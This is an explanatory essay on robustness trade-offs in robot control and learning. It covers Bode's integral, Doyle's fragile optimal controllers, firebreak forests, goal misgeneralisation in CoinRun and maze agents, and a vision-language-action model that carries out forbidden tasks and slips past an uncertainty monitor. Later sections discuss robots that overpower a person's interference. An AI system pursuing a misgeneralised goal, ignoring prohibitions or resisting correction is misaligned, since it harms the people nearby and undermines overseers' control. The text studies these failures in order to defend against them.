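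Trained policies can perform much worse when developers choose the wrong conditions to protect against. In adversarial training, a developer makes tiny changes to the camera images, chosen to cause as much error as possible, and trains the network to respond correctly anyway. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested improved versions of this method on driving, mobile robot navigation and gesture recognition. The loss of accuracy on ordinary images still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. People rarely alter individual pixels to confuse a robot in an office, so these networks did worse in common conditions to gain protection in very rare ones. Training on variation that robots do encounter, such as moved cameras, has worked much better.

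### The waterbed effect

In some systems, the trade-off is a mathematical law. Suppose an arm uses feedback to hold a tray level while something shakes it. At each frequency of shaking, feedback multiplies the error by a factor |S|, called the sensitivity. A value of 0.5 means that feedback halves the error, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. The engineer Hendrik Bode showed that, under certain conditions,

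∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity

The natural logarithm, ln, is negative where feedback reduces the error and positive where feedback amplifies it. The negative and positive areas must cancel, so any reduction at some frequencies brings amplification at others. Engineers compare this to a waterbed, which rises in one place when someone pushes it down in another.

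Suppose feedback halves every disturbance slower than 2 cycles per second. If all the amplification falls between 2 and 4 cycles per second, feedback doubles the disturbances there. If the designer can spread it evenly from 2 to 20 cycles per second, disturbances in that range grow by only 8%. So the amplification does little harm if it is spread thinly or falls at frequencies where nothing shakes the tray. Spreading it has limits, though, because it requires motors and sensors that respond very fast.

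Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, set out the conditions:

- The system is linear, so that twice the push produces twice the response, and its behaviour doesn't change over time.
- The loop responds weakly enough to very fast signals. Technically, the formula for the loop has at least two more poles than zeros, which are the roots of its denominator and numerator.
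- The system is stable without feedback, and stays stable with it.

If the system is unstable without feedback, the integral equals π times the sum of the rates at which its unstable motions grow, so amplification must exceed reduction. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) uses stick balancing to explain a closely related limit. For a weight on top of a light stick, the growth rate is √(g/length), or about 3.1 per second for a one-metre stick and 6.3 for a 25-centimetre one. The excess of amplification over reduction is therefore twice as large for the shorter stick.

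Bode's theorem holds only under certain conditions. Emami-Naeini and de Roover also give an example with only one more pole than zeros, in which the integral is −π/2, so feedback reduces errors more than it amplifies them. People who cite Bode to argue that every gain in robustness requires a loss elsewhere are claiming much more than the theorem proves.

### Optimal for the model, fragile in the machine

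A controller can also be optimal for a mathematical model and fail on a real machine that differs very slightly from it. In 1978 the control engineer John Doyle proved this for a standard method, linear quadratic Gaussian control. The method takes a linear model with random disturbances and noisy sensors, and finds the controller that minimizes a combined measure of error and effort on average. A controller that can measure the system's full state is guaranteed to tolerate fairly large errors in the model. Doyle showed that this guarantee disappears when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

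*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) reproduces Doyle's example with a controller that acts ten times a second. The optimal controller becomes unstable if the motor's effect is 0.07% stronger or 2% weaker than in the model, and no real motor matches its specification that closely.

They then searched for a policy with a simple form of reinforcement learning, which scored each candidate by the same cost but didn't use the model to build the controller. The best policy it found had a cost about 8% above the optimum and was nearly as fragile. It became unstable if the motor was 1.1% stronger or 3.7% weaker. A company could train such a policy on one robot, copy it to another of the same type, and find that a small difference between their motors makes the second robot shake until it falls off the table.

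Randomly perturbing the commands during training made the policy more robust, and larger perturbations increased robustness further but reduced performance more. Here the tradeoff is well worth making, since a slightly worse average matters much less than instability. Doyle's example is also an awkward case, in which a single random disturbance pushes both of the system's variables at once. It proves that optimal controllers can be fragile but doesn't show how often they are.

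### Robust yet fragile

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, make a broader argument with a model forest, a 32 by 32 grid where each site is either empty or planted with a tree. A spark lands on one site, and fire destroys every tree connected to it. Sparks are more common in some places than in others, and a planner who knows the pattern chooses where to plant so that as many trees as possible remain, on average, after a fire. Good layouts have blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, with small blocks where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. On average, trees still stand on more than 90% of the sites after the fire.

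But a single tree planted in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest, many hit the large blocks. The layout handles the fires it was designed for very well but is extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected fires. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) calls this behaviour "robust yet fragile" and says it inevitably accompanies highly structured design.

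Engineered systems sometimes fail this way. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried a backup flight computer. Both computers crashed within moments of each other because of the same fault in software left over from Ariane 4. That software wasn't needed at that stage of the flight. The backup could protect against a broken chip in the main computer, but not against a mistake that both computers shared.

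However, much of the model forest's fragility came from maximising average yield and was not inevitable. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) gave the planner of a similar forest a strong dislike of large losses. Average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with an even stronger dislike, and fires that destroy everything disappeared. The largest blocks were also smaller, so a gap in a firebreak should do less damage, although they didn't test this. They warn that yield could fall further in other models.

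In *Scientists search for secrets of robust systems* (Steele, 2000), Doyle also describes the trade-off in less gloomy terms. An airbag protects people in a fast collision but can kill someone if it goes off in a car park. Doyle says an engineer who shifts the vulnerability systematically still achieves "a net win".

### Do these limits apply to trained policies?

Bode's law applies, at least approximately, to the fast loops that hold a robot's joints in position, including those underneath a VLA. It doesn't apply to most of the changes that make current policies fail, because a polished table or a reworded request isn't a vibration with a frequency, and a neural network that turns images into movements isn't linear. No known conservation law requires a policy that learns to cope with moved cameras to get worse at something else. In published results, further training on varied scenes instead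 raised ZimaBlue's average as well as its camera score.

Doyle's result applies better, as a warning about simulators. A policy that scores almost perfectly in one simulated world may depend on details of that simulation that no real robot reproduces. Training in many slightly different simulated worlds is a sensible precaution, for the same reason that perturbing the commands helped Venkataraman and Seiler.

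The forest is only an analogy, but it can help a designer decide what to test. Any mechanism added for robustness can create its own failures. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) reports that adversarial training gave robot controllers new kinds of error, which an overall accuracy score can hide. After fixing one weakness, a developer should therefore rerun the old tests as well as the one for that weakness. For example, if a failure detector stops the mug robot whenever its view is hazy, someone has to check what happens when it stops in front of a fire door.

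### Changing the room instead

Suppose a developer would have to spend $500,000 on data and testing to make a mug-handling robot work on mirrored tabletops, while a tablecloth costs $20. Covering 100 mirrored tables in an office would cost $2,000. Making the program robust is cheaper only if customers have more than 25,000 mirrored tables in total.

Preparing a room costs money at every site, but a developer pays for robustness once and then copies the program at almost no cost. This is roughly why factories fix their lighting and bolt parts into place, while companies that want to sell household robots in large numbers can't rely on such measures. A factory that runs one robot in the same spot for ten years has little reason to pay for a program that would also work in a kitchen.

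A robot program can succeed much more often in a narrow operating domain. Kim's simple script completed every prepared scenario but failed most attempts in widely varied conditions. If a factory handles only parts like those in the prepared scenarios, the script may be all it needs. Driverless taxis show that a limited domain can still be commercially useful. Waymo's cars covered their 271.3 million miles in five urban areas, and the company didn't have to make them handle snow first.

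A narrow domain reduces the number of conditions a program faces, but the program still has to be robust to those that remain. Five urban areas still contain cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans, and a fenced factory cell still has worn grippers and parts that arrive upside down.

The program also has to recognise when it has left its domain, which can be harder than working inside it. If a robot may lift at most 800 grams, a force sensor in its wrist can detect a heavier mug as soon as the arm takes the weight. A rule against reflective tables is much harder to enforce, because a vision system that misidentifies a reflection as a mug is unlikely to detect that the table is reflective. Manufacturers should therefore define the domain, as far as possible, by quantities the robot can measure. A person has to check any other limits, and may miss a warning about mirrored surfaces deep in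 the manual.

Domains also change without anyone deciding to change them. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars were on mapped streets they had driven many times, but the conditions no longer matched the domain.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Everything so far assumes that the program has the right goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when it has the wrong one. In one experiment, they trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

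They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the intended one. Running right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward in training, so nothing in training favoured the coin. The game generates its levels at random to teach agents to cope with variety, and the agent had learned to do so, but the coin's position at the end of the level had never varied.

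A robot that competently pursues the wrong goal can be worse than one that is simply incompetent. Suppose a robot is meant to put dirty mugs in the dishwasher. If it can't find its way around a new office, it gets stuck in a corner. But a robot that navigates perfectly and has learned to collect whatever stands beside the sink will put someone's medicine in the dishwasher if it was left there. Making that robot more robust to bad lighting would let it make the same mistake in the dark.

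In these games the problem was fairly easy to fix once someone knew that the coin's position was the cause. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a method that doesn't need this knowledge. In their main example, a simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. If only 1% of the training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most about 1% of the available reward, so ordinary training may never correct this habit. Training on randomly drawn mazes, called domain randomisation,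 still produced the mistake until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of them.

Their alternative concentrates training on mazes with high regret, the gap between the reward the policy gets and the most that any policy could get there:

regret = best possible reward − reward obtained

A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is outside the corner, so training keeps returning to those mazes. A maze where nobody could reach the cheese has zero regret, so regret-based training doesn't focus on it, as worst-case training can. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of mazes had the cheese elsewhere, and some worked with fewer. Their weakness is that they rely on the best possible reward, which a program usually has to estimate. In a harder game with keys and chests, poor estimates made one of these methods do worse than domain randomisation.

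Retraining may not erase a wrong goal either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them first with one target and then with another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects that it had never had to choose between. In about 90% of pairs, a single score for each object predicted which one the agent would pick more often. Agents trained on a second target were also still drawn to features of the first. These are toy mazes, but developers train robot policies in stages too, so a test of the latest task alone could miss a preference left over from an earlier one.

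### "Do not put the bowl on the stove"

Robustness can defeat a safety instruction. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tested the robot policy OpenVLA in the simulated scene that LIBERO's ten Goal tasks share. When told not to do a task, the robot did it in 95 of 120 attempts (79%), about as often as it succeeded when told to do a task (78%). In the other 25 attempts it reached no goal, as sometimes happened with ordinary instructions too.

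A simple detector could find the word "not" in the network's internal activity, but the activity that represented the goal hardly changed. The researchers also tried replacing the instruction partway through an attempt, and the robot followed the new one in only 35% of 285 attempts.

OpenVLA is an older model, its training instructions for these tasks contained no prohibitions, and the test used a single scene, so newer robots may do better. Still, a monitor that looked for signs of uncertainty raised an alarm in only 21% of the attempts in which the robot did the forbidden task. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction. For the stove, this could mean separate software that blocks any movement into the space above it, whatever the policy outputs.

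A robot can be too sensitive to words. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that responded to a complaint about a useless explanation with a command to walk. An AgiBot X2 robot, asked whether it could imagine a soft embrace, performed a hug that nobody had requested. These cases don't show how often such mistakes happen, but they do show that a robot should respond to what a person means, and that a heavy robot shouldn't default to moving when the meaning is unclear.

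### When to stop

Roboticists often demonstrate robustness by interfering with the robot. In two examples described earlier, a humanoid kept pulling at a door until it got past the person interfering, and an arm grasped a drawer again after someone pulled the drawer from its hand. But in a real building, a person who holds a door shut usually has a reason. If a program treats every push as a disturbance to overcome, making it more robust also makes it harder for people to correct.

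A robot therefore needs to distinguish a bump from an objection, and it often can't. A reasonable rule is to compare the cost of stopping with the harm of carrying on. If stopping costs K and a mistake would cost H in the same units, the robot should stop when

chance of a mistake > K / H

Suppose each stop takes ten minutes of an attendant's time. If the worst outcome is a dropped paper cup that takes five minutes to clean up, the robot should never stop to prevent it, because stopping takes longer than the cleanup. If the worst outcome is a scald that the owner would give 10,000 minutes of work to prevent, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a scald exceeds one in a thousand. When stopping is itself dangerous, as it was when driverless cars halted on fire hoses, the robot should move somewhere safe before it stops.

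The rule depends on a good estimate of the chance of a mistake, and these estimates tend to be worst in unfamiliar conditions. A robot near people should therefore lean towards stopping when its surroundings look unlike its training data.

A direct command to stop should skip this calculation and shouldn't depend on a policy that may follow only a third of new instructions. A physical button that cuts power to the wheels is more dependable, though an arm holding a full kettle needs a stop that keeps the kettle upright. The stop function may need to be the most robust part of the robot, because it has to work in bad light, in a noisy room and after the policy has crashed.
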